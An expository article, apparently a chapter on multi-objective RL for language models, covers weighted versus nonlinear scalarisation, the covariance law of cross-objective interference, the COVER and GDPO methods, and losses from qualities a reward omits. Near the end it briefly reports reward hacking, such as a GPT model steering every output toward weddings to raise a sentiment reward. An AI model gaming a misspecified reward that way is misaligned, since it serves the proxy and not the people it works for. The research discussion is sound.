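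*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the achievable outcomes as a flat-sided shape with *deterministic* policies at its corners, which always make the same choice in the same situation. With $K$ objectives, the best outcome needs a mixture of at most $K$ of these policies, so two are enough for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constructing stochastic mixture policies for episodic multiobjective reinforcement learning tasks* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2009) had already discussed the advantages of random choice when objectives conflict.

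### Flat fronts and sudden jumps

Even if the right weights exist, a developer may be unable to find or use them. Lu and colleagues attribute this to existing algorithms, because most favour deterministic policies and the results can be extremely sensitive to the weights.

Their running example has two states and two actions, which makes four deterministic policies. Three of these are on the front, with average returns from the first state of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). The policy at (4, 8.5) is best when the weight on the first objective is below 1/6, the one at (6.5, 8) is best between 1/6 and 1/2, and the one at (12.5, 2) is best above 1/2. Every other efficient compromise lies on a straight line between two neighbouring points and is optimal only at a weight of exactly 1/6 or exactly 1/2. At those weights every point on the line ties, so training could end anywhere on it. A developer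 who wanted (9.5, 5) could set the weight to exactly 1/2 and still get (12.5, 2).

This may be why weighted sums perform worse in practice than the theory suggests. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compared algorithms in test environments with discrete actions and observations, and concluded that scalarisation often struggles to approximate the Pareto front accurately.

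Lu and colleagues propose adding a randomness bonus to the reward. The bonus rounds off the flat stretches, so that each set of weights has exactly one best outcome and a small change in the weights moves that outcome only a little. On four simulated robot-control tasks, their algorithm did better than earlier weighted-sum methods. On one task, making the bonus too large lowered final performance, because the policy was then being trained on a noticeably different problem.

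RLHF already contains a term of this type, the KL penalty. We can see its effect by treating the three policies as three possible replies to one prompt, each equally likely at the start, and using the weighted total as the reward in the exact solution for the best policy. The table gives the resulting share of (10, 0) replies.

| Weight on the first objective | No penalty | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
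|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0% | 23% | <0.1% |
| 0.49 | 0% | 38% | 12% |
| 0.50 | anything from 0% to 100% | 42% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 46% | 88% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 63% | >99.9% |

A strong penalty lets the developer adjust the balance gradually. When the penalty is weak, moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the share of (10, 0) replies from 12% to 88%, and few developers can justify their weights to the second decimal place. But even with the penalty, the share of (4, 4) replies stays below its initial one third for any weights and any value of $\beta$.

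The convexity proof also assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to replies, but a real network has a limited number of parameters. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally produce a mixture of their answers. Because a language model writes word by word, it can mix two kinds of reply by choosing its opening words at random, either "I'm sorry" or "Adults can take", and continuing accordingly. But it still has to be good at both kinds, and a small policy might do worse than specialists, as Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed reward models did. If a network can't represent the mixture, the dents return, and its best compromise may be one that no weights select. Training may also stop short of the optimum for a given set of weights, since an objective's progress depends on how it covaries with the total reward, as the next section explains.

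### The average outcome and the individual outcome

The coin-tossing policy averages (5, 5), but every one of its answers scores zero on one objective. Similarly, in the painkiller example, a chatbot that gives the full answer to seven users in twelve and refuses the other five averages about 6.1 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, slightly better than an answer that scores 6 on both. But the five users it refuses learn nothing about the dose, the other seven read the dangerous dose without a warning, and it chooses whom to refuse at random, regardless of who is at risk.

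A developer who cares about this has to decide when to apply the rule that turns several scores into one. Suppose the rule is to take the lower of the two scores. It can apply to a policy's average scores, or to each answer separately before averaging:

| Policy | Average scores | Score of the average outcome | Average score of individual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
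| Always (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss is the best policy in the third column and ties for the worst in the fourth. The third column is the *scalarised expected return* and the fourth is the *expected scalarised return*. *gTLO* (2022) notes that the two generally differ when the rule is not a weighted sum. With a weighted sum they are always equal. Equal weights give a 5 to both the coin toss and a policy whose every answer scored (5, 5). Any other weights also give the two policies the same score, so a weighted sum cannot express a preference between them. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) similarly object to methods that consider only expected returns, arguing in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the spread of outcomes is particularly important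 in applications such as autonomous driving.

Maximizing the lower of the two *average* scores adds less than one might expect. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) connects that goal to the weights that make the best achievable total as small as possible. With the three policies, the best total is the larger of $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, which is smallest at equal weights, where it is 5. The highest value the lower average can reach is also 5, and the coin toss reaches it, so the rule recommends the coin toss.

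Using each reply's lower score as its reward gives the three replies 0, 0 and 4, so the (4, 4) reply wins. A scalar reward can therefore represent this compromise, although no weighted sum of these scores can. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the weighted sum and the minimum as two of many scalarisation functions, with the minimum suited to someone who wants protection against the worst case. A milder alternative is to take the square root of each score before computing the weighted sum. With equal weights of 0.5, the totals are about 1.6, 1.6 and 2. The (4, 4) reply wins again because the first few points on each objective now count for more than the last few.

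Non-linear rules are harder to use when an agent takes many steps. Standard reinforcement learning splits the total return into the reward for the current step and the return from everything after it. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) explains that this split fails when a non-linear rule applies to the total. The paper uses weighted sums instead and cites Lu and colleagues in support. A reward model that scores a complete reply once avoids the problem, but it could return if the developer wanted to protect a quality of a whole conversation.

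An ordinary reward model isn't restricted to weighted sums either. If annotators judge replies as a whole and prefer a (4, 4) reply to one that scores zero on either objective, the model will give the (4, 4) reply the highest reward. But pooling separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness can make a compromise harder to select than it would be with a weighted sum, as the Borda counts of the three painkiller replies showed.

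### One set of weights for every request

Fixed weights also fix how much of one objective makes up for a loss in another. With 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, three extra points of helpfulness offset seven lost points of harmlessness, whether the user asks for a recipe or for the lethal dose of a drug. That is reasonable only if a point of harmlessness means the same thing in both conversations. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that usually no single trade-off works best for all tasks. Developers can let the weights depend on the prompt and still get one number per reply, but then someone has to choose weights for kinds of requests that nobody has seen yet.

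In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model an agent that chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. Under a fixed linear policy, the agent adds up weighted scores for each action and converts the difference between the totals into a probability, using the same S-shaped function as Bradley-Terry. If the task has any positive weight, raising its value enough while the weights stay the same pushes the probability of breaking the rule towards one, even in situations where people never approve of breaking it.

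Suppose the rule is worth 5 points and the task's value has a weight of 0.5. The agent breaks the rule 27% of the time for a task worth 8, and more than 99% of the time for a task worth 20. Setting the task's weight to zero would prevent this, but the agent would then do badly where people want the task completed. Brennan and colleagues show that even the best fixed weights fall short of the optimum when some situations call for an absolute rule and others for a compromise. Their theory concerns an idealised population of agents that reproduce when their actions are rewarded, and their experiments use small neural networks, so their work does not show how often deployed language models behave this way. In any weighted sum, however, a large enough gain on one objective can outweigh a penalty on another, which is one reason some training methods, covered in a later section, impose constraints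 instead of weights.

### The dispute over scalar rewards

The best-known defence of using a single reward score is DeepMind's *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to recognise dirty utensils, handle them, remember where they belong, and perhaps persuade small children to make less mess. Even a reward of one point per round pebble collected might, in a complex enough world, lead an agent to study tides, build tools and found a pebble-collecting company.

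Most of the paper is about where abilities come from, and only a short passage concerns which goals a reward can express. Silver and colleagues state there that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and that one can in principle choose a reward to induce any behaviour. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem and expect a general solution to maximising reward to cover such special cases.

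Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reverse that last argument. They consider a scalar to be a special case of a list of rewards, because it is a list with only one entry. Both sides have a point. A developer who has several scores and a settled rule for combining them can turn the problem into a scalar one, but can't recover the separate scores from the total. With weights of 0.5 each, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all become 5, so a developer who kept only the totals could not tell which objective had failed or calculate the totals for weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

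In one of their arguments about what scalar rewards cannot express, Vamplew and colleagues repeat the point that no weights favour a solution in a concave region of the Pareto front. Given the analysis Lu and colleagues published two years later, that argument still holds for deterministic policies and for developers who care about individual outcomes, but not for average scores when the policy can choose at random.

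Their other example is a strict order of priority, or *lexicographic* order, in which harmlessness always comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties. If scores are continuous, no single number can represent this order. If they are whole numbers from 0 to 10, multiplying harmlessness by 11 and adding helpfulness works, because a one-point lead in harmlessness then outweighs any lead in helpfulness. This works only for comparing individual answers. When training averages over many answers, a policy can lose 0.1 points of average harmlessness, gain 2 points of average helpfulness and raise its combined score.

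Silver and colleagues describe a squirrel's abilities as serving a single goal, such as reducing hunger. Vamplew and colleagues reply that evolution may select for reproduction alone, but the animals it produces have separate drives for food, water, company and avoiding pain, and the importance of each changes with the animal's condition. They accept that an artificial agent with a scalar reward might likewise develop internal objectives, but they think it more practical to design the objectives explicitly than to hope the agent finds them. The comparison with animals is weak evidence about language models, because a reward model could also take context into account and still output one number.

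Their practical case is stronger. People rarely know the right trade-off in advance, disagree about it, and change their minds. If the agent learns about each objective separately, its overseers can review its behaviour, see which objective lost out and switch to another policy prepared in advance. The agent could also detect an unfamiliar trade-off and pass the decision to a human. This argument requires only that a scalar reward is hard to specify correctly at the first attempt, as the GPT-4o update illustrates, not that it is unable to represent good behaviour. Neither paper tests its position experimentally. Keeping the scores separate also only postpones the choice between them, because in Vamplew and colleagues' scheme, as in Silver and colleagues', something still has to rank the available policies before the agent can act.

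## Why training favours the objective that is easiest to improve

Even when the objectives are weighted well, a model reaches the best outcome only through many small updates, and each update depends on the responses the model is giving at the time. An objective can therefore get worse during training even if it would score well at the best outcome. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) uses the term *cross-objective interference* for training that improves some objectives while others decline, and derives a rule that predicts whether the next update will help or harm an objective.

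### The covariance law

*Covariance* measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive if responses that score above average on one tend to score above average on the other, and negative if they tend to score below average on the other. Its magnitude also grows with how much each quantity varies. In symbols, $\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)=E[ab]-E[a]E[b]$, where $E$ is the average over the model's own responses.

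For a single prompt, let $p(y)$ be the current probability of response $y$, $s(y)$ its combined score and $r_m(y)$ its score on objective $m$. Lu and Jiang treat an update as a small version of the KL-penalised problem from the first section. The penalty now applies to moving away from the current policy instead of the starting model, and a small step size $\eta$ takes the place of $1/\beta$. The solution has the same form as before:

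$$p^+(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{Z}.$$

When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s(y)}$ is close to $1+\eta s(y)$, and the total $Z$ is close to $1+\eta\bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the average combined score. Dividing one by the other gives

$$p^+(y)\approx p(y)\,\big[1+\eta\,(s(y)-\bar s)\big].$$

With $\eta=0.1$, a response that scores one point above average becomes about 10% more likely. To get the new average for objective $m$, multiply both sides by $r_m(y)$ and add up over all responses. The change in the average is

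$$\eta\,\big(E[r_m s]-E[r_m]\,\bar s\big)=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s).$$

An objective improves if its scores covary positively with the combined score and declines if they covary negatively. With many prompts, the average covariance across prompts determines whether it improves or declines.

The combined score never declines under this rule, because its covariance with itself is its variance, which can't be negative. Training on a weighted sum therefore can't make every objective decline at once, but one can decline while gains on the others more than make up for it.

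The law also explains why easy objectives improve first. Suppose a model is being trained to solve a hard maths problem accurately and concisely, with equally weighted yes-or-no scores for the two objectives. Half of its responses are already concise, but only one in a thousand is correct. A yes-or-no score that is 1 with probability $q$ has a variance of $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 for conciseness and about 0.001 for accuracy. If the two scores are uncorrelated, conciseness initially improves about 250 times as fast as accuracy. Training can only make good responses more common if the model already produces some.

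### How an objective with half the weight can decline

For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term per objective:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j).$$

One of these terms, the objective's weight times its variance, always raises the objective, but the other terms can lower it.

Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, harmlessness scores have one of 0.1, and the correlation between them is −0.4. Their covariance is $-0.4\times0.5\times0.1=-0.02$. With weights of 0.5 each,

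$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{helpfulness},s)=0.5\times0.25-0.5\times0.02=+0.115,$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{harmlessness},s)=0.5\times0.01-0.5\times0.02=-0.005.$$

Harmlessness declines even though it has half the weight, because most of the variation in the combined score comes from helpfulness, and more helpful responses tend to be slightly less harmless. The combined score still rises, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

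For both objectives to improve, harmlessness needs between 2 and 12.5 times the weight of helpfulness. If the weights add up to 1, harmlessness needs a weight between about 0.67 and 0.93. Harmlessness declines if its weight is below that range, and helpfulness declines if it is above. A stronger conflict narrows the range. At a correlation of −0.8, the ratio has to be between 4 and 6.25, and at −1 no weights improve both.

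Lu and Jiang's own example has only two responses, one of which is better for the objective in question while the combined score favours the other. The painkiller replies fit this description. With the earlier weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the full answer wins by 7.5 to 7, although it scores only 4 for harmlessness and the answer with a warning scores 7. If $p$ is the probability of the full answer, the covariance between harmlessness and the combined score is

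$$p(1-p)\times(7-4)\times(7-7.5)=-1.5\,p(1-p).$$

This is negative unless the model always gives the same reply. With $\eta=1$, every update adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the full answer. A model that starts at 50% gives the full answer 62% of the time after one update, 92% after five and 99% after ten. Its average harmlessness falls from 5.5 to 5.1, 4.2 and 4.0 at those points. The decline slows only because the answer with a warning has almost disappeared, so a covariance close to zero doesn't necessarily mean an objective is safe.

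### Why the sign can change during training

The covariances change as the model learns and its responses change. In the example with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1, suppose training makes nearly every response helpful and the standard deviation of helpfulness shrinks to 0.1. With the same correlation and equal weights, the covariance of harmlessness with the combined score becomes $0.5\times0.01-0.5\times0.004=+0.003$, and harmlessness starts to recover. The sign changes when the standard deviation of helpfulness falls below 0.25. By then, though, the model may have nearly stopped giving the safer responses, which would make the recovery slow.

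An objective can also improve first and decline later. A model that rambles until it runs out of space will solve more maths problems if it learns to stop, so accuracy and conciseness rise together at first. Once its responses contain only the steps it needs, shortening them further means leaving out a step.

### Which objectives declined in experiments

Lu and Jiang tested this on three small open models from Alibaba: Qwen2.5-1.5B in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, and the base version of Qwen3-1.7B. The models practised on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 100 problems held back for testing. Each response could earn three yes-or-no rewards:

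- Accuracy required the correct final answer.
- Clarity required a marked final answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list or the words "first" and "then".
- Conciseness required the response to be shorter than the average of all training responses so far.

They also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on each objective alone, to separate interference from the general instability of reinforcement learning. The table gives the results on the test problems, with length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

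| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 2% | 3% | 989 |
| Accuracy | 54% | 89% | 505 |
| Clarity | 13% | 95% | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 36% | 99% | 113 |

Training on accuracy alone made most responses clear as a side effect and halved their length. Adding the other two rewards shortened responses to 113 tokens and lowered accuracy by 18 points. With all three rewards, accuracy peaked at about 50% and then fell by 14 points. With the accuracy reward alone, it fell by 6 points from its peak, so most of the 14-point decline came from training on the objectives together.

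They then compared the plain weighted sum with eight other existing methods for balancing objectives and with their own method, COVER. They counted an objective as declining only if it fell from its peak by more than both 15% of its range and the noise in its curve while another objective improved.

| Model | Existing methods with declining accuracy | Fall with weighted sum | Fall with COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
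| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 8 of 9 | 14 points | 4 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 9 of 9 | 16 points | 12 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 1 of 9 (weighted sum) | 20 points | 4 points |

The largest fall was 42 points, on the Qwen2.5 base model with MGDA, which looks for a single update that helps every objective. The only existing method that avoided a decline on that model, PAMA, failed to learn the task. Clarity also fell on the instruction-tuned model, by 10 points with Lagrangian and 8 with Tchebycheff. When Lu and Jiang repeated the comparison with GRPO, nearly all the declines were again on the Qwen2.5 models.

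Accuracy also fell on two larger models, from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 51% on Ministral-8B, but it rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's responses also became shorter, but only to about 650 tokens, while those of the models that lost accuracy ended at about 100.

The same thing happened on other tasks with a plain weighted sum. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens and the share that passed their tests fell from 57% to 42%. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They covered less of the reference summary (5%, down from 24%), while the share of the generated text that matched the reference rose.

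Much of this may be due to the conciseness reward. Its target is the average length so far, so the target falls as the model writes shorter responses, and a length that earned the reward early in training may not earn it later. When the model was trained on this reward alone, its responses shrank to two tokens. A fixed word limit would not have had this effect.

The experiments provide little evidence about harmlessness. Lu and Jiang included a safety dataset, but they scored harmlessness with a classifier that detects toxic language, not dangerous help, so it could have missed a loss of harmlessness. The model also scored 99.9% before training, which left almost no room for improvement.

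The paper is a preprint, and its comparison of methods also rests on one run per method and model, with 100 test problems. With that few problems, a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The 14-point fall under the weighted sum is better supported, because it is an average over three runs.

### Where the covariance law falls short

Lu and Jiang checked the law by measuring covariances during training. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the covariance between helpfulness and the combined score was negative on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness ended 4 points below where it started. This conflict was partly due to their scoring, which measured helpfulness by counting words up to 150 but also rewarded short responses. As the law predicts, the covariance for accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was about six times as large while accuracy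 was rising as after it levelled off.

However, the law did not predict the main result. On MATH-500, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score was almost never negative, yet accuracy fell by 14 points from its peak. On XSum, the covariance for coverage was negative on only 2% of prompts, yet coverage collapsed. A common test for conflict, which compares the directions in which each objective would move the network's parameters, also found no persistent conflict on MATH-500.

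Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the law covering only a single update. That can't be the whole explanation, because a training run is a series of single updates, and accuracy would not fall if each of them improved it. A more likely reason is that the derivation treats each prompt separately and assumes tiny steps. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to stop early on easy problems can also cut short its reasoning on hard ones. The test problems also differ from those used to measure the covariances.

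The law doesn't explain why Qwen3 did so much better than Qwen2.5 either. For this, Lu and Jiang turn to a condition under which training can't stall. If $V$ is the average combined score, $V^*$ its best value and $\nabla V$ its gradient, the condition is

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert\nabla V\rVert^2\ge\mu\,(V^*-V)$$

for some positive $\mu$. In other words, the slope has to stay steep as long as there is room to improve. They show that $\mu$ is larger if the model already gives the best response fairly often, if that response has a high combined score, and if the training signals from its individual tokens reinforce one another. Where $\mu$ is small, a model might get stuck at responses that do well only on the easy objectives. This is still a hypothesis, because some of the quantities in $\mu$ are too expensive to compute for a modern language model. Even a model that satisfies the condition could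 lose accuracy on its way to a high combined score.

### Raising the weight of an objective that falls behind

After each batch of responses, COVER measures the covariance between each objective's reward and the training signal, and averages it over recent batches. If an objective's average is below a target, COVER increases its weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight directly, but raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

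The first version of the paper, from February 2026, called the method *covariance-targeted weight adaptation* (CTWA) and compared it with seven existing methods. It described CTWA as giving the most balanced results, with targets of 0.15 for one objective and 0.08 for the other two. The revised paper varies the target for accuracy on the Qwen2.5 base model:

| Accuracy target | Final weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Length |
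|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (weighted sum) | 33% | 36% | 15 points | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 35% | 17 points | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 39% | 13 points | 118 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 44% | 10 points | 189 |

An accuracy target of 0.15 had no benefit over a weighted sum. Higher targets helped, but accuracy never reached them, so COVER kept raising accuracy's weight at every step. By the end of the run with the highest target, accuracy had nearly three quarters of the total weight. Responses were longer, and fewer earned the conciseness reward. Lu and Jiang accept that COVER protects one objective at the expense of another.

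Fixed weights might work as well as COVER's changing ones. Lu and Jiang tested this on IFEval by fixing the weights at the averages that COVER had used. Instruction following was 4 points lower than with COVER, and helpfulness was 4 points higher. They take the drop in instruction following as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters, but differences of this size over three runs are weak evidence.

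COVER also reacts slowly. On XSum, coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, before its weight had increased much, and ended as low as it did with the plain weighted sum. The method worked better on MBPP, where the pass rate fell gradually, and reduced the drop from 14 points to 9. The best target also differed between the two model sizes tested. A target of 0.40 was best for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but on the 7-billion-parameter version only 0.10 reliably reduced the fall and kept final accuracy above the weighted sum's.

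### What GRPO loses by normalising the total

GRPO can weaken the training signal even when the rewards don't conflict. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*, which sets how strongly an update encourages or discourages that response. With several rewards, GRPO usually normalises only their total.

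Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, used an example with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards to show that GRPO loses information when it normalises the total reward. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the better response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. GRPO therefore encourages a response that satisfies both objectives no more strongly than one that satisfies a single objective.

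Their alternative, *group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation* (GDPO), normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

$$A=\frac{r_1-\text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{sd}(r_1)}+\dots+\frac{r_n-\text{mean}(r_n)}{\text{sd}(r_n)}.$$

A response that earns both rewards now gets an advantage of +1.41, and a response that earns one gets +0.71. GDPO then rescales the advantages in each batch so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger.

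Separate normalisation matters most when one objective is much harder than another. Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a maths problem. One is correct but too long, eight are wrong but short, and seven are both wrong and too long.

| Response | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, too long | 1 | +0.85 | +2.8 |
| Wrong, short | 1 | +0.85 | +0.7 |
| Wrong, too long | 0 | −1.10 | −1.2 |

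GRPO treats the only correct answer the same as the eight short wrong ones. GDPO encourages it about four times as strongly, because correct answers are rare in this group. But GDPO can also amplify rare mistakes. If the automatic checker had accidentally accepted a wrong answer instead, that answer would have received the same large advantage.

Separate normalisation also fixes the earlier example with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. Dividing each score by its standard deviation is equivalent to giving harmlessness five times the weight of helpfulness, which is within the range of 2 to 12.5 where both improve. Under the covariance law, two equally weighted objectives always both improve with this method, unless their correlation is exactly −1. With three objectives it can fail, because two that rise together can outweigh the third. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music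 into programs, uses GDPO to stop the rewards that vary most from dominating the total.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples doesn't work. They take three responses with scores of 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. Every total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing. They say GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, and it does for each reward separately, but the two sets are exact opposites and cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights.

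### Results with GDPO

Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, first trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised the smaller model's accuracy from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8%, and its rate of correct formatting from 76% to 81%. The larger model gained 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in formatting. Part of the improvement may come from the change in scale, since the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

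Next they trained three models on competition maths, rewarding correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, the hardest of their five tests, the results were:

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
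| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made responses much shorter and less accurate, but accuracy fell less with GDPO. In all fifteen comparisons (five tests on each of three models), GDPO had fewer overlong responses than GRPO. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and level in one, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong when applied to accuracy.

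With GDPO, the model still improved on the easier objective first. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps under both GDPO and GRPO, and its accuracy dropped in the same period. Accuracy then recovered and kept rising with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

The covariance law can't explain the early drop under GRPO. With two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards, a correct response totals at least 1 and a wrong one at most 1, so a wrong response can never score higher than a correct one. The covariance between accuracy and the total therefore can't be negative on any single prompt. As with Lu and Jiang's results on MATH-500, the likelier cause is that what the model learns about length on some problems affects its reasoning on others.

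When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 in training DeepSeek-R1-7B, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They conclude that if one objective is much easier than the others, the model may maximise it whatever its weight.

It worked better to give the length reward only to short responses that were also correct. A wrong response then gets nothing, however short it is, so the model no longer gains by cutting out reasoning that it needs. With this reward and GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 57.7% on AIME, compared with 55.4% before training, and the share of overlong responses fell from 85.6% to 12.3%. With GRPO, the same reward gave 53.3% accuracy and 29.2% overlong responses. Responses could therefore be made shorter without the earlier loss of accuracy,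 although accuracy was lower under the stricter limit on length, where almost no responses were overlong.

The experiments on programming problems used a third reward, for code that runs without errors. Models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO models produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on all four test sets. All three objectives can be checked automatically. Scores for helpfulness or harmlessness would come from a reward model, and GDPO would amplify that model's errors along with its useful signal.

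## What happens to qualities the reward leaves out

The objectives discussed so far all had some weight in the reward, but developers also leave qualities out because they forget them, cannot measure them or assume that the model will keep them anyway. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case in which a GPT model was trained on a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored especially well and the reward gave no weight to relevance, so the model learned to steer every output towards a wedding, whatever the prompt.

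### Three qualities and nine units

Suppose three qualities share 9 units of a resource, and the true value of the outcome is the sum of the square roots of their shares. Each extra unit a quality receives therefore adds less value than the one before. The reward counts only the first two qualities, and the model starts with most of the resource in the third.

| Split | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
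| (1, 1, 7) | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| (2, 2, 5) | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The reward rises at every step, but the true value rises only until the split is even and then falls. The last step raises the reward by 0.24 and lowers the true value by 0.76. If the model had started at (3, 3, 3), training would have raised the reward from 3.46 to 4.24 and lowered the true value from 5.20 to 4.24.

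Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. Their model makes five assumptions:

- More of any quality is always better.
- The qualities share a limit, and raising any one of them uses up some of it.
- Each quality has a minimum.
- The reward counts only some of the qualities and rises with each of those.
- The optimiser continues until the reward is as high as the limit allows.

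If the process converges, every omitted quality must be at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could raise the reward further by shifting some of the resource from an omitted quality to a rewarded one. Changing the weights on the rewarded qualities does not prevent this, because the reward still leaves out the omitted ones.

How much this matters depends on how bad the minimum is. With square roots, the true value never falls below 4.24. With logarithms, it would fall from 3.3 at the even split to 0.7 when the third quality had 0.1 units, and to −3.9 when it had 0.001. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can exceed any bound if every extreme outcome is either impossible or undesirable and an omitted quality can fall far enough.

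One paper gives the example of a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing, but the reward covers only the first two. Total utility rises, levels off and then drops below where it started. The paper presents this as unlimited loss, but its formula doesn't allow that. The formula caps the sum of the squared scores at 100, so a negative score uses as much of the resource as a positive score of the same size. The highest reward comes from setting the omitted qualities to zero, which gives a total utility of about 14, compared with a best possible total of 20.

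They also studied two repairs. One holds the omitted qualities at their starting levels. This prevents the loss but can also prevent any gain. At (1, 1, 7), for example, if the third quality is fixed, the resource is already split in the best way between the first two. The other repair changes the reward during training so that it always covers the qualities for which an extra unit currently adds the most value. From (1, 1, 7), a developer would reward the first two qualities and stop or change the reward at (3, 3, 3). This requires frequent checks, an optimiser that doesn't waste the resource, and someone who can observe the omitted quality. It would suit a quality that is impractical to score on every response but can be checked occasionally.

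The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) recorded a concern about whether the results apply to real-world settings. Whether they apply to language models depends on what the qualities the reward includes share with those it leaves out.

### Paying for part of a job

Employers face the same problem when they can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the tested skills. In the paper's main model, how burdensome a worker finds the job depends only on the total attention they give to all their tasks, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others.

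Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on tasks that compete with it. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employer can measure some of the work well. Employers can also restrict competing activities, or give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

In RLHF, a large $\beta$ acts like a weak bonus because it keeps the policy close to the starting model. This is a good choice if the starting model already does well on the qualities the reward omits. In the nine-unit example, a model at (3, 3, 3) should get no further training on this reward, while a model at (1, 1, 7) benefits from some.

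*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economic model to AI systems. It assumes that a system divides a fixed amount of effort between qualities as if it were maximizing a mix of the reward and what its developer wants. Suppose the two count equally in the mix, and the reward gives equal weight to every quality it includes. The omitted quality then has half the effective weight of the others. When each quality's value is the square root of its share of effort, the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, so the split is (4, 4, 1) and the true value is 5.00. The omitted quality loses two thirds of its share but still gets some effort.

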